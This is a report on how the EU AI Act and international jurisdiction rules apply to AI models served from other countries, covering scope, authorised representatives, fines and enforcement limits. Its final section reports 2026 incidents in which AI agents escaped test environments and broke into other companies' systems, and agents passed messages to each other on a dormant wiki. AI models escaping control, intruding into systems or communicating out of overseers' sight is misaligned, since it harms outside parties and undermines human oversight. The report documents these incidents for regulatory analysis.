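# Enforcing AI safety rules on models served from other countries

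## How one country's law can apply to a model running in another

Most people who use a large AI model have no copy of it. They reach it over a network, from almost any country, while its weights, the numbers that determine its answers, stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. Lawyers and engineers have no single name for this arrangement, so this report uses the term "remotely served model". Running such a model to answer a request is called inference, as opposed to training, and the company that developed it and offers it under its own name is its provider. The provider's staff, machines and money are often all outside the country whose government writes safety rules for these models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this among the main difficulties of AI governance, noting that harm may occur in a country other than the one where a company built or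 trained the system, and that firms can relocate to avoid stricter rules.

International law treats making a rule and enforcing it as separate powers. A state may make rules for a good deal of conduct abroad, but with few exceptions it may compel obedience only within its own territory. This limits every attempt by the users' country to regulate a model served from another country.

### One request from Lyon

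Suppose a user in Lyon types a question into a chatbot provided by a company in San Francisco. The app encrypts the text and sends it to an address that the provider controls. The provider's software checks the account, adds its own instructions to the question, perhaps runs a filter over it, and passes everything to the cloud company that rents it computing power. The cloud company's network then automatically selects a data centre with free capacity, a step called inference routing, which the provider's settings may restrict. If the data centre is in Switzerland, chips there that already hold a copy of the weights compute the reply, which reaches Lyon within seconds. When the user asks a follow-up question a minute later, a data centre in another country may handle it.

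Police faced a similar problem before AI regulators did. In *Investigative Jurisdiction*, a study of how investigators obtain emails from foreign companies, Shurson (2025) imagines a London case in which an American provider keeps the contents of a suspect's messages in Iceland, copies some of them to Britain, and stores the account details in Ireland. Messages in transit are split into packets that take different routes. Shurson considers the location of the data often arbitrary, and several states no longer treat it as a condition for jurisdiction. With a chatbot, both the data and the computation move between countries.

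In the Lyon case, France is the market state, where the users are, and the EU has the same role for most AI rules. Switzerland is the hosting state, where the servers are. The United States is the home state, where the provider is based.

France can act on whatever the provider has in France, and on people there who deal with it. If the company has a Paris office, a French bank account or unpaid invoices from French customers, a court can seize those assets. A court can also order French internet access providers to block the chatbot's address, or French firms to stop buying the service. But a company can sell subscriptions by card from California without an office in France, so there may be nothing to seize. French police also cannot enter its San Francisco headquarters or shut down a machine in Switzerland.

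Swiss authorities could impound the servers in Switzerland, or order the data centre's operator to drop the San Francisco customer. That would interrupt only one site, and the provider's other copies of the model would answer the next request from Lyon. The operator may also know little about what the model is doing because, as *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out, the company that trains a model is often not the company that serves it, and the user is a third party.

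The United States has power over the company because the company is based there. An American court can summon its directors, freeze its accounts and demand its documents. If a law authorizes it, the government can forbid the company to offer the model at all, and the company must then comply on every server it rents, including those in Switzerland. The cloud company is also subject to the law of its own home state, which may be a different country. But the United States may have no reason to act, since the user is in France, any harm may be there as well, and the provider may not have broken any duty under American law.

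In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins write that the United States has jurisdiction over the developers and the EU has jurisdiction over a market they want to sell in. They suggest that a state with neither kind of jurisdiction might gain some influence by hosting the computers. They also warn that laws covering infrastructure abroad can be difficult to enforce and that other states may contest them.

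### Making a rule and enforcing it

The classic case on the two powers is the *Lotus* case, decided in 1927 by the Permanent Court of International Justice, a forerunner of the International Court of Justice. In August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish collier on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its French officer of the watch, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France objected that Turkey had no jurisdiction over him, but the Permanent Court ruled for Turkey. It held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of ..." unless some rule permits it, but found no comparable ban on a state applying its law at home to acts that took place abroad. It added that courts in many countries already treated an offence as committed on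 their own territory if its effects occurred there.

Turkey could punish Demons because his ship sailed on to a Turkish port. If the captain had turned back to Marseille, Turkey would have had the same right to apply its criminal law but could not have arrested Demons. Similarly, the provider of a remotely served model never has to enter the country whose law applies to it.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarised the modern rules in its 2018 Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, which is not binding by itself. The Restatement defines jurisdiction to prescribe as a state's authority "to make law applicable to persons, property, or conduct", and jurisdiction to enforce as its authority "to exercise its power to compel compliance with law" (quoted in Ryngaert, 2021, *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*). A separate category,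 jurisdiction to adjudicate, covers the power of courts and tribunals to apply law in particular cases.

Dodge, Roberts and Stephan, who drafted the Restatement's chapters on jurisdiction, write in *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* (2018) that enforcement has remained strictly territorial since the *Lotus* case. A state needs another state's consent to enforce anything in that state's territory (section 432). States' freedom to make rules has narrowed a little, since section 407 now requires a "genuine connection" between the state and whatever it regulates. On adjudication, they find almost no international limit apart from immunities. When a court claims jurisdiction over a foreign defendant on thin grounds, other governments refuse to recognise and enforce the judgment, but they do not protest that the court has broken international law. A regulator can therefore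 win its case against an absent provider and still have a ruling that no foreign court will enforce.

### Territory, effects and nationality

William Dodge lists six usual forms of genuine connection in UC Davis School of Law's *The Customary International Law of Jurisdiction in the Restatement (Fourth)*. Rules for AI providers rely on territory, effects and the nationality of the company. The other three, which are the nationality of the victim, the protection of the state itself and universal jurisdiction over certain crimes, matter little here. Two pages of H2O's open legal casebook, *Chua Han Mow v. United States* and *United States v. Walczak*, reproduce the wording.

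Section 408, on territory, covers persons, property and conduct inside a state. Switzerland could rely on it to require every data centre in the country to check who is running which model. Lehdonvirta and colleagues discuss this kind of compliance check.

Section 409 covers conduct elsewhere "that has a substantial effect within its territory". The EU AI Act is an example. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), providers outside the Union must comply if the outcomes of their systems affect people inside it. California does something similar on a smaller scale. Its SB 942, cited in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), covers AI systems "publicly accessible in California" with over a million monthly users, wherever the company is registered. Jurisdiction based on effects can be hard to distinguish from jurisdiction based on territory, because supplying a chatbot to someone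 in Lyon could count as conduct in France or as conduct in California with an effect in France. Shurson also describes a narrower "targeting" test, which requires an intentional connection with the territory. A subscription page in French with prices in euros would presumably meet it, but a service that a few French people happened to find might not.

Under the nationality principle in section 410, a state can regulate its own nationals abroad, including companies. The United States could use it to demand test results from the San Francisco provider for a model that runs only on Swiss servers and has only French customers. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to the firms that operate data centres. A government can treat an operator's headquarters in its territory as a "jurisdictional hook", a basis for claiming the right to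 regulate what happens in the operator's data centres abroad.

So three governments can have a lawful claim over one reply, and no settled rule ranks them. The previous Restatement, from 1987, held that international law required a state to ask in each case whether applying its rules was reasonable, given other states' interests. The drafters of the Fourth Restatement dropped this requirement, reasoning that states do not behave as if they were under such a duty. Ryngaert accepts that the practice is missing, but argues that broader principles such as non-intervention and proportionality still set some limit. He also objects that the drafters never defined how strong a territorial link has to be, and doubts that clearing a dollar payment through an American bank is enough. One could have the same doubt about a few seconds of computation in a Swiss data centre. The EU's claim over a chatbot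 with many European users is much less unusual. According to *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (2024), few international lawyers dispute that states have broad authority to extend their laws abroad.

A country's law can apply to a model without giving that country control of it. Richardson and colleagues argue that, for data centres, whether a country with a legal claim can get data or restrict the use of chips depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

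### Orders to companies abroad

The "strictly territorial" limit on enforcement is less clear than it sounds, because a court can order a company to produce data from a country where the court's own police cannot act. If an American court orders the San Francisco provider to hand over logs stored in Switzerland, state practice suggests that the United States has not enforced its law in Switzerland. The United States acts only on its own territory, and the company retrieves the logs. Dodge notes in the UC Davis School of Law article that such orders have not drawn the protests one would expect if other governments saw them as enforcement abroad. In a dispute over a US warrant served on Microsoft for data in Ireland, none of the foreign governments that filed briefs, including Ireland, described the warrant as enforcement abroad.

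States where a foreign company only offers its services have also tried to make it comply with their orders, though they have less power over it. Shurson describes a case in which a Belgian prosecutor demanded user data from Yahoo!, which objected that it was an American company and that Belgium was enforcing its law outside its borders. Belgium's Court of Cassation agreed that enforcement is generally territorial but found a sufficient link to Belgium. It reasoned that no Belgian official had to act abroad, that the offence of not complying took place in Belgium, where the data was due, and that Yahoo! took part in the Belgian economy by offering its services there. Shurson considers such orders a departure from the rule that enforcement is territorial, but would allow them for digital evidence in criminal cases, with deference to another state if it has a stronger connection.

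An AI regulator could use the Belgian reasoning to demand a provider's test results, but it would still need a way to pressure the provider to comply. Belgium used a financial penalty, which puts pressure on a company only if it has assets the country can seize or wants to keep doing business there.

### What safety rules ask of a provider

How much this matters depends on what the rule requires. Existing rules mostly apply to the model and its developer, wherever the replies come from. Ansari compared the EU's threshold for extra duties, a revoked American reporting order and the British code of practice, and found that all three are based on the computing power used in training and none imposes an obligation on inference. For the Lyon request, the duties therefore fall on the company in San Francisco and would be the same if the reply came from Norway or Japan.

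The EU's AI Act is a good guide to the types of duty a law can place on model providers. Providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into products) must draw up technical documentation and cooperate with the authorities, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) sets out. The most capable models count as posing systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk to the public or the market. *Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires their providers to test the models, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against intrusion. The Commission can also demand access to a model for its own evaluation and order a model off the market.

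| Obligation | What the provider does | What a market state can do if the provider refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Records how it built and tested the model | Collect whatever the company has published |
| Risk assessment | Identifies large-scale risks and reduces them | Commission its own study from outside |
| Evaluation access | Opens the model to official testers | Test the public version as a customer |
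| Incident reports | Tells the regulator what went wrong and what it did about it | Rely on victims, journalists and other governments |
| Withdrawal | Stops offering the model in the territory | Block the service; forbid local firms to resell it |

Evaluation access is the clearest example of how much a regulator depends on the company. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request access to the source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to change the system's state during a test, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the evaluation. Without cooperation from a company in San Francisco, officials in Brussels have only the access of an ordinary customer. They can put dangerous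 questions to the chatbot, but they usually cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it, and they cannot test the version without safeguards.

Withdrawal is the one duty that a market state can largely impose by itself. The European Commission may order it as an urgent interim measure if it sees a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement. If the provider ignores the order, governments can turn to the companies that carry or sell the service locally. The law professor Dan Jerker B. Svantesson calls such steps "market destroying measures". He prefers them to attempts to punish a firm worldwide because they affect only its business in the market concerned. He even wants states to agree to use only these measures, which would end the threat of arresting visiting chief executives.

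Blocking a chatbot in France gives only limited protection against AI safety risks. It stops people there from using the chatbot, unless they can get around the block, but it doesn't stop someone in another country from using the same model to break into a French hospital's network. To address that risk, a regulator needs risk assessments, access for testing and incident reports, all of which have to come from the provider.

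Companies sometimes comply with rules that would be hard to enforce against them. *The Challenges Faced by the Extraterritorial Scope*, an article on the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, notes that a majority of websites changed their terms for handling personal data, even though firms with no presence in Europe might seem to have little to fear from the law. Many of the sites' owners presumably wanted to keep their European visitors. A provider with a large European business has the same reason to hand over its documents, unlike one that earns nothing there.

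## The EU AI Act and providers outside the Union

A company in San Francisco that offers its model to people in Europe has to comply with the EU AI Act, wherever its servers are. Article 2(1)(a) applies to providers that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, confirms that the July 2026 amendments kept this wording.

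Model providers have had to comply with their duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. Companies whose models were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidance for providers.

### Who the Act covers

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product such as a chatbot, which combines the model with an interface, the company's instructions and perhaps some filters. The duties that matter most for large-scale risks, such as adversarial testing and incident reports, apply to models, though most of Article 2(1), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces, concerns systems.

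| Clause of Article 2(1) | Whom it covers | Models or systems |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Providers that supply the EU market, wherever they are | Both |
| (b) | Organisations in the EU that use a system in their work ("deployers") | Systems |
| (c) | Providers and deployers outside the EU, if someone uses the system's output in the EU | Systems |
| (d) | Importers and distributors | Systems |
| (e) | Manufacturers that sell a system with their own product, under their own name | Systems |
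| (f) | Authorised representatives of foreign providers | Both |
| (g) | Affected people in the EU | Neither by name |

Clause (c), the broadest, covers foreign companies "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", even if they never sold anything there. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing for providers, explains that legislators wanted to stop organisations from sending European data to an AI system abroad and taking back only the result. Without it, a French bank could have a contractor in India rank its job applicants with software that no European regulator had authority over.

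Slaughter and May also point out that the clause might cover, for example, the provider of an image generator if someone uses it to make an image in the United States, India or China and another person shares that image on social media in the EU. Recital 22, in the Act's explanatory preamble (Council of the European Union, 2024), is narrower because it refers to output that is *intended* for use in the Union. But a recital can only help a court interpret an article, and the word "intended" does not appear in clause (c).

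Clause (c) does much less about the risks that the model rules address than its broad wording suggests. Suppose someone in Brazil uses an American chatbot with no European customers to write malware, then runs the malware on a French hospital's network. One could argue that the chatbot's output has been used in the Union, which might bring the chatbot under the Act's rules for systems. These include bans on certain practices and duties to label AI-generated content. But the American company would not have to test the model for systemic risks or tell the AI Office about the attack, because those duties apply only if someone has placed the *model* on the EU market.

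### Supplying a model from abroad

Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time, in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. In July 2025 the Commission explained how it understands this in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission (2025) gives nine examples there, and four of them describe remotely served models:

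- developers in the EU can call the model through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program use another;
- customers in the EU can use it through a cloud computing service;
- the model is part of a chatbot on a website available in the EU;
- the model is part of a mobile app in EU app stores.

The weights do not have to enter Europe in any of these cases. The other examples include downloads, physical copies and installation on a customer's own machines. The last example is a model that a company uses only internally, if the internal process is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the Union. After the 2026 intrusions, it became a practical question how far that example extends to models never offered in the EU.

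Once a model is on the EU market, the provider's duties also cover earlier work done outside the EU. The Commission counts a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities, and treats the provider's later versions of it as the same model. A company training in Texas must therefore assess systemic risks throughout the model's life. It may have to notify the Commission before training ends, because the deadline is two weeks after it becomes clear that training will pass 10^25 operations.

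Some developers supply only other businesses. The San Francisco company might sell access to its model to a firm in São Paulo, which builds a translation app on the model and offers the app in France. The Commission considers the model to be on the EU market from the day the app enters that market, and treats the San Francisco company as the model's provider. If the San Francisco company has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other firms' products, the São Paulo firm becomes the provider instead.

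That rule closes an obvious loophole, but the São Paulo firm must now give the AI Office documentation for a model it did not train, and possibly risk assessments and access for testing as well. It does not have the model's weights, and the company that does has just said it wants nothing to do with Europe. The Commission can hold someone responsible but may learn very little about the model. The São Paulo firm will presumably drop the model or stay out of France.

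The guidelines do not settle whether a line in the terms of use is enough to count as a clear exclusion. Slaughter and May found the same problem in the rules for systems. The Commission's guidelines on transparency exempt providers from responsibility for "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" use further down the chain, but its draft guidelines on high-risk systems suggest that restrictions in usage terms may not suffice. The firm expects providers to combine their terms with technical measures. A company that bans European use in its terms but accepts French bank cards and phone numbers would have a weak case. Its case would be much stronger if it checked billing addresses and refused connections from EU networks, even if some users got around the checks.

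The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts. The Commission acknowledges in its FAQ that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, though the Commission will base its own enforcement on the guidelines.

### A representative inside the Union

The Act tries to make up for the absence of a provider established outside the EU by requiring it to appoint a representative established inside. Under Article 54, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the provider must do this by written mandate before placing a general-purpose AI model on the market. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can then write to the representative as well as the provider, or instead of it.

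According to *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*, a summary by the compliance vendor The Art of Service, the representative must verify that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other obligations. It must also keep a copy of the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the model went on the market. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why.

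The ten-year copy may be the most useful part of this for a regulator, because it should keep some record of how the company built and tested the model on EU territory, held by someone a European court can summon. The representative is less useful for collecting fines, which Article 101 imposes on the provider. A small compliance firm in Vienna or Dublin is unlikely to have €600 million anyway. The representative's duty to resign also means that the AI Office loses its local contact at about the time it starts to need one.

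Providers of some open-source models don't need a representative. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires large companies to get separate permission. The provider must also not charge for the model, and the Commission considers a provider to be charging if it hosts the model only on its own platform and makes users pay or watch advertisements there. Qualifying providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk.

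This bears on Chinese developers in particular, because several of them publish their weights. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it widely known in January 2025, under the permissive MIT licence. R1 builds on an earlier model, V3, for which DeepSeek's technical report gives 37 billion parameters active per token (a token is a word or part of one) and 14.8 trillion training tokens. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token:

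6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek-R1's base model was trained with about a third of the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and the extra training for R1 was small by comparison. So unless the Commission designated R1 as a systemic-risk model on other grounds, DeepSeek could probably serve it to Europeans from China without appointing a representative in the EU under Article 54. A later model above the threshold would need a representative even if its weights were open.

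If a provider is required to have a representative in the Union but has none, the Commission can demand that it appoint one, fine it, and ultimately order it to take the model off the market. These measures are hard to enforce because they are all directed at the same company outside the Union that failed to appoint a representative.

### From questions to fines

Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission three powers over model providers, which it can back with fines under Article 101. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the three powers as an escalating sequence.

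Article 91 lets the AI Office require the provider of any general-purpose model, not only the most capable ones, to hand over technical documentation, test results and whatever else it needs to check compliance. Christoph considers this power the basis for everything else. That seems right, especially for foreign providers, because officials can find out so little from outside.

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model if the documents it obtained are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can prompt such an investigation by issuing a formal alert. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. If the model is on servers in California or Switzerland, the provider has to give access to the code and weights. Articles 91 to 93 do not authorise officials to enter a building, inside or outside the EU.

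Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, including appointing a representative; to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one; or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Customers of a remotely served model never had a copy to return, so in practice the company would close European accounts, refuse API calls from European customers and remove the app from EU stores. It would continue to serve the same model to everyone else.

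Before asking a provider for any measure, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with it. If the provider then offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often promise to change their behaviour and avoid a formal finding against them.

The fine has one ceiling for every kind of breach. Under *Article 101*, as published by the European Commission, it is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies whether the provider broke a substantive rule, gave misleading answers, denied access for an evaluation or ignored a requested measure, as long as it acted intentionally or negligently. (Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access. Article 101 contains no such tier.)

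For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the most the Commission can impose is

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

For a provider with turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, because 3% of its turnover would be less than that. A start-up with sales of €50 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, and a laboratory with no sales could be fined as much. These are maximums, and the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

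Christoph estimates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion, based on the turnover of the whole group. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover, so a company that puts its AI work in a separate subsidiary might argue that only the subsidiary's turnover counts. The Court of Justice would probably have to settle this, and it has full power to cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

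### The first requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers took effect, the AI Office used them to send formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a partner at Prighter, which acts as a representative for such providers, so he saw the process from their side. He describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

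Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office now expects a provider to have checked whether its model counts as general-purpose and whether it poses systemic risk, drafted the documentation and appointed a representative. On Mätzler's reading, the provider should also have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, or found another way to meet the same obligations. Providers of systemic-risk models also got questions about their additional duties under Article 55.

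These basic questions are a sensible place for a regulator to start with companies abroad. They take little effort to send, and the regulator learns fairly soon, before there is an emergency, which providers have someone in the EU who answers letters.

The letters were headed "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request but faces a fine for an incorrect or misleading answer. The July 2026 amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), introduced the same distinction for some AI systems. However, Article 101 makes it an offence to ignore a request under Article 91, with no exception for simple requests. A provider that ignored its letter because of the heading would be taking a considerable risk.

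In May, three months before the requests, Christoph wrote that the AI Office could begin either by questioning everyone who had signed the code, as routine supervision, or by waiting for something to go wrong. He preferred routine requests, partly because they would expose weak compliance early. He also noted that companies that had not signed could expect more requests and more detailed ones. Meta was the most prominent of these companies when he wrote, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had all signed.

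### If a provider refuses

Suppose the San Francisco company, with its €20 billion turnover, answers the first letter but refuses to let officials test its model. The Commission sends it preliminary findings, hears its objections and imposes the maximum fine of €600 million, which the company doesn't pay.

The Commission has a fairly strong position inside the EU. Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a Commission decision that requires a company to make a payment is directly enforceable in every member state, so the Commission does not have to sue for the money. A national authority checks that the decision is authentic and attaches an enforcement order, and the country's ordinary debt-collection rules then apply. National courts can hear complaints about how the money is collected, but only the Court of Justice can suspend collection. An appeal against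 the fine does not automatically suspend it.

The Commission could therefore collect from whatever the company owns or is owed in France. The law is harder to apply if Europeans pay an Irish subsidiary, because a decision addressed to the American parent does not make the subsidiary's money the parent's. The Commission could still collect from the parent's shares in the subsidiary, which are property in Ireland and may be worth a lot if most European sales go through the subsidiary.

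None of this helps with assets in California, where Article 299 has no force, and foreign companies have left European fines unpaid before. The effect of the €600 million fine then depends on the size of the company's European business. If it sells €4 billion a year in the EU, the fine is 15% of one year's sales there, and paying is likely to be cheaper than leaving. If it sells €100 million a year, the fine equals six years of European sales, and the company would probably leave. The Commission would then lose its influence over the model without learning whether it was dangerous.

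The Commission could also tell the company to withdraw the model, but Article 93 applies only to providers. The Commission cannot use it to order a cloud company to remove the model from its catalogue, or a German software firm to stop building on it. Article 2(1)(d) covers importers and distributors of AI systems, but not of models. The Commission would have to rely on the rule about excluded markets, under which a firm that gets the model abroad and builds it into a product for Europeans can become the model's provider. Such firms often have offices and money in the EU.

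The AI Office has more options against the company's own chatbot. Since July 2026 it has been the exclusive supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own model, with the powers of a product-safety authority. Under the amended Act it can inspect business premises and copy data held there on any medium, but only if the premises are "located in the Union". As a last resort against a serious risk, EU product-safety law also allows authorities to have online intermediaries restrict access to a service. Some governments have tried a similar measure, network blocks, against chatbots.

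The AI Office can add daily penalties as well, of up to 5% of average daily turnover on the most natural reading of a badly worded clause. For the San Francisco company that is

0.05 × (€20 billion ÷ 365) ≈ €2.7 million a day,

which would pass the €600 million limit after about seven months. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties in passing but sets no rate for them. The daily penalties apply to breaches of the rules on systems, such as those on labelling, and the AI Office could not use them to force the company to open its model for a systemic-risk evaluation. It could only make the company's European business more expensive to run in other ways.

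### Why the Commission might hold back

A refusal would put heavy demands on a small office. Christoph describes the unit for systemic-risk models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The July 2026 amendments require "adequate resources" for the AI Office but give no number and leave funding to the normal budget process. They also gave the office much more work by making it responsible for chatbots and other systems as well as models.

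The European Commission has added some enforcement capacity. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, and secure channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel could be especially useful for overseeing providers abroad, since an employee in San Francisco can report things that inspectors from Brussels cannot go and see. Still, seriously evaluating a frontier model requires specialists whom the companies also want to hire, and defending a €600 million fine in court takes years of lawyers' time.

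Europe depends on the same companies, so threatening to take their models off the market is unattractive. Of the five signatories that Christoph names, only Mistral AI is European. If the Commission withdrew a leading American model, the provider would lose revenue, but European businesses that had built products on the model would notice first, and some would have no equally good replacement. A regulator that has to cut off tools that its own hospitals and software firms use to punish a provider will hesitate, and the provider knows this.

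The American government has opposed some EU technology rules. In February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum telling officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign fines and rules that burden American technology companies. In April, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice. After the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European services, and named Mistral among the companies that benefit from the American market. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Act, from entering the country.

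That was the reaction to a €120 million fine on X under a law about online platforms. A €600 million fine on a leading AI company, or an order to withdraw its model, would probably provoke a stronger one. It might hurt European exporters with no connection to AI, and their governments would complain to the Commission. But the Commission fined X knowing roughly what would follow, so American opposition does not rule out enforcement. The case took two years from the opening of proceedings to the fine, which is a long time for a model with a dangerous flaw to stay in use.

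A dispute between the Commission and a provider outside the Union would most likely end in a negotiated settlement. The Commission could accept binding commitments under Article 93, the provider could keep its European customers, and neither would have to find out how much of a fine could be collected. Whether this protects the public at all depends on what the provider promises and whether the AI Office has the staff to check.

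Foreign providers cannot ignore the Act, and those that serve everyone from one model may find it cheapest to give everyone the European version. Slaughter and May point to the rule that AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks. Anthropic announced a technique for marking the text its models write, despite angry reactions from users who feared that it would affect the output. The law firm treats this as a case of a company changing its product worldwide to meet a European rule, since running a separate version of a model for each region often takes too much computing power.

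## The AI Office's questions about the 2026 intrusions

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI first said that they included GPT-5.6 Sol "and an even more capable pre-release model", as KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's later technical report gave the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model".

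On 30 July, Anthropic said some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, according to a news report carried by Euronext. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Google later reported that a Gemini model had also entered three companies' systems during a test.

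The AI Office gained the power to fine model providers a few days after Anthropic's announcement. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duties to assess risks and report incidents apply to models on the EU market, and OpenAI says it never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Letters in October and November

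Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public. An official said at the time that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". The AI Office found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

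It is not entirely clear which letter contained which questions. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests about the intrusions to October. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had hit any EU-based organisations. But when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, spoke about the requests on 9 and 14 October, she listed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, had reported much the same topics in September, so Virkkunen may have been describing the letters sent to more than 30 providers from August. She also said several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über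 KI-Risiken* (2026).

The November questions are better documented. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a report by the news site Rapporteur, according to which the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic:

- how many incidents there had been;
- where the EU was affected;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
- what they knew about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

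The AI Office had good reason to ask for a number. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an escape in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a repository of software packages. OpenAI's agents also spent two months passing messages to each other in about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI later filed an incident report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission would not say when it arrived. The Code of Practice gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Neither deadline obviously applies to unintended agent behavior that does no measurable damage.

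Both companies had replied to the Commission by early December. The Commission said it was still assessing the answers, and it has not published them. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Its sources suggested that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Fining a provider for the July intrusions themselves would be difficult because they took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine model providers began. The Commission would have a stronger case against a failure that continued after that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment for a model still on sale, or against a misleading answer to one of its requests.

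### The Commission's argument and its critics

A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and had "an impact on the EU market", as in the Hugging Face case. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the interview, adds that the incident affected customers in the EU and that the Commission compares it to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

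Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service if the agent escapes during development. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, also thinks the intrusion probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moments when a company places something on the market or puts it into service.

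International law would probably allow the EU to regulate on the basis of such effects, but the Act doesn't contain an effects-based rule for models. Putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, and OpenAI presumably did not intend its test model to attack Hugging Face.

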